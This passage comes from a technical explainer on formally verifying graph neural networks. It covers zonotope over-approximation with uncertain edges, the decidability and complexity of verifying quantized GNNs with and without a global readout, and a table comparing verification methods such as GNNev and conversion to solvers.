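This formula is exact and ranges from 0 to 3. An ordinary zonotope has no products, so it would have to replace α₁α₂ with a new independent factor. The range would then extend down to −1, which no message can reach. Keeping α₁ also lets later layers use the same edge strength instead of treating the edge as present in one layer and absent in the next.

Over-approximation enters in several places, starting with the activation functions. For an input x between −1 and 1, the method could replace ReLU(x) with ½x + ¼ plus an error of up to ¼ in either direction, which adds a new factor for that neuron. With fixed edges, the activation functions are the only source of imprecision, because the message-passing step is exact.

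Uncertain edges add two more approximations. First, the factors representing these edges vary continuously, so a set containing the graphs with and without an edge also contains matrices that match neither graph. Second, a GCN divides by the square roots of the nodes' edge counts, which no polynomial can reproduce exactly over a continuous range. Some earlier methods changed this division to simplify it, but Ladner and colleagues point out that a proof for the changed network doesn't apply to the original without a bound on the difference between them.

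The later version of the paper gives the example of an attacker who controls part of a power grid and can destroy certain connections. Ladner and colleagues' method covers every subset of the uncertain edges, with no limit on how many fail together. But the formulas can grow quickly. Multiplying a set with 10 terms by one with 20 can produce 230 terms (10 + 20 + 200), and each message-passing layer requires another multiplication.

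### What an algorithm can decide over all graphs

GNNev and the zonotope method start from a given graph with a fixed set of nodes. Verifying a property for all graphs is a different problem, and whether an algorithm can solve it depends on the numbers the network uses and on how the network combines information from the nodes.

| Network | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, classifies whole graphs | Does some graph of any size produce a given kind of output? | Undecidable |
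| Real numbers, classifies nodes, limited number of neighbours | Does some graph produce such an output at a node? | Decidable |
| Fixed-width numbers, sums, no global readout | Do linear conditions on a node's features guarantee linear conditions on its output in every graph? | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed-width numbers, sums, global readout | Does a condition on a node guarantee its class in every graph, or the reverse? | coNEXPTIME-complete |
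| The same, with a limit on the number of nodes | Does a counterexample within the limit exist? | NP-complete |

Sälzer and Lange established the first two results. The undecidability result does not rule out proofs for particular networks.

In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study networks that store every number in a fixed number of bits, including ordinary 32-bit networks as well as compressed ones. Each node has only finitely many possible states, but the graph can have any size. One example is a network that detects bots in a social network. The precondition is that an account sends at least 100 messages a minute, and the postcondition is that its bot score is at least 0.6. Their method translates the network and the negated property into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample exists.

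A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with its size, but the best known algorithms may take exponential time. "Complete" means that it is among the hardest such problems. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result establishing the same complexity for networks with rational weights, yes-or-no node features and a ReLU capped at 1.

*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer et al., 2026) shows that adding a global readout, which combines the features of all the nodes, raises the complexity of verification to NEXPTIME or coNEXPTIME, depending on whether the task is to find an example or to rule one out. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check, and it is provably different from NP. A readout works like an extra set of edges joining every pair of nodes, so it doesn't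 make the network harder to run. It does make searching for a counterexample harder, because those edges must join all the nodes of a graph whose size is unknown.

These results apply to useful networks, since the networks in Chernobrovkin and colleagues' tests on protein interactions kept nearly all their accuracy with 6-bit numbers. Limiting the number of graph nodes lowers the problem's complexity to NP, the same as for verifying a feedforward network, but a proof then doesn't cover larger graphs. Even this limited problem is hard, as their prototype illustrated.

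### Properties of every graph that contains a structure

GNN-Infer's relaxed properties apply to every graph that contains a given structure. Neither paper on fixed-width networks addresses this condition directly, but their results have consequences for it.

Every non-empty graph contains the single-node structure. An algorithm that could decide all relaxed properties of real-valued graph classifiers could therefore also decide properties of all graphs, which Sälzer and Lange showed to be impossible. For fixed-width networks that classify nodes using sums, an algorithm can decide a relaxed property of a single node, because this is exactly the problem that Sälzer and colleagues solved.

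Describing larger structures requires conditions on neighbours. The logic of Chernobrovkin and colleagues can express "at least two neighbours satisfy this condition" or "all neighbours satisfy it", and can nest such statements to describe neighbours of neighbours. It can therefore describe trees rooted at the target, as long as the conditions concern one node at a time. It can't require two different paths to end at the same node, so it can't describe a triangle. An analyst could drop the requirement that the paths meet and check the property on a larger class of graphs. A proof would still hold for every graph with the triangle, but a counterexample might not contain one.

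Many relaxed properties are false, as in the search network, where an unvisited node can always gain a visited neighbour. A decision procedure would return a counterexample graph. It could also check some of the preconditions that GNN-Infer learns from data, because a sum network's first-layer result on the full graph is an expression in this logic. So for fixed-width networks, it could in principle prove some likely properties, but the worst-case complexity is prohibitive and the existing implementations are prototypes.

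### Choosing a method

| Method | Possible answers | Graphs covered | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion and an exact solver | Proof or counterexample | One fixed graph | Feedforward messages and updates; sum, mean or maximum |
| GNNev | Proof or counterexample | One graph with limited changes to listed edges | GraphSAGE with ReLU; sum, mean or maximum |
| Matrix polynomial zonotopes | Proof or inconclusive | One graph with any subset of its uncertain edges | GCN with any element-wise activation |
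| Logic for fixed-width networks | Proof or counterexample, in principle | All graphs | Sum aggregation |

If the edges are fixed and the graph is small, conversion is the most flexible option because it allows complicated message functions, edge features and a choice of many solvers. If an attacker or a fault can change the edges, GNNev is the better choice when few edges are fragile and a definite answer matters. The zonotope method suits GCNs with curved activations or many uncertain edges, provided an inconclusive result is acceptable.

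Nguyen and colleagues expected conversion to save effort by reusing existing tools, but native verifiers can save some of that effort too. GNNev uses Gurobi for the search and reads models directly from PyTorch Geometric, a standard library for graph networks, so users don't have to convert them. But its developers had to work out constraints and bounds for each type of aggregation, and a new architecture would require more of this work.

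The user has to supply the property to be checked, because none of these native methods infers properties, and GNNev can check only that a prediction stays the same. An analyst who doesn't know what to check still needs a tool like Prophecy, which requires a fixed list of neurons to record. Conversion provides that list. GNN-Infer could infer a rule from a small structure, and a native verifier could then test the rule on a full graph with uncertain edges. If the rule's precondition refers to inner neurons, GNNev would have to be extended to test it, because its users can restrict only the input features and the edges.
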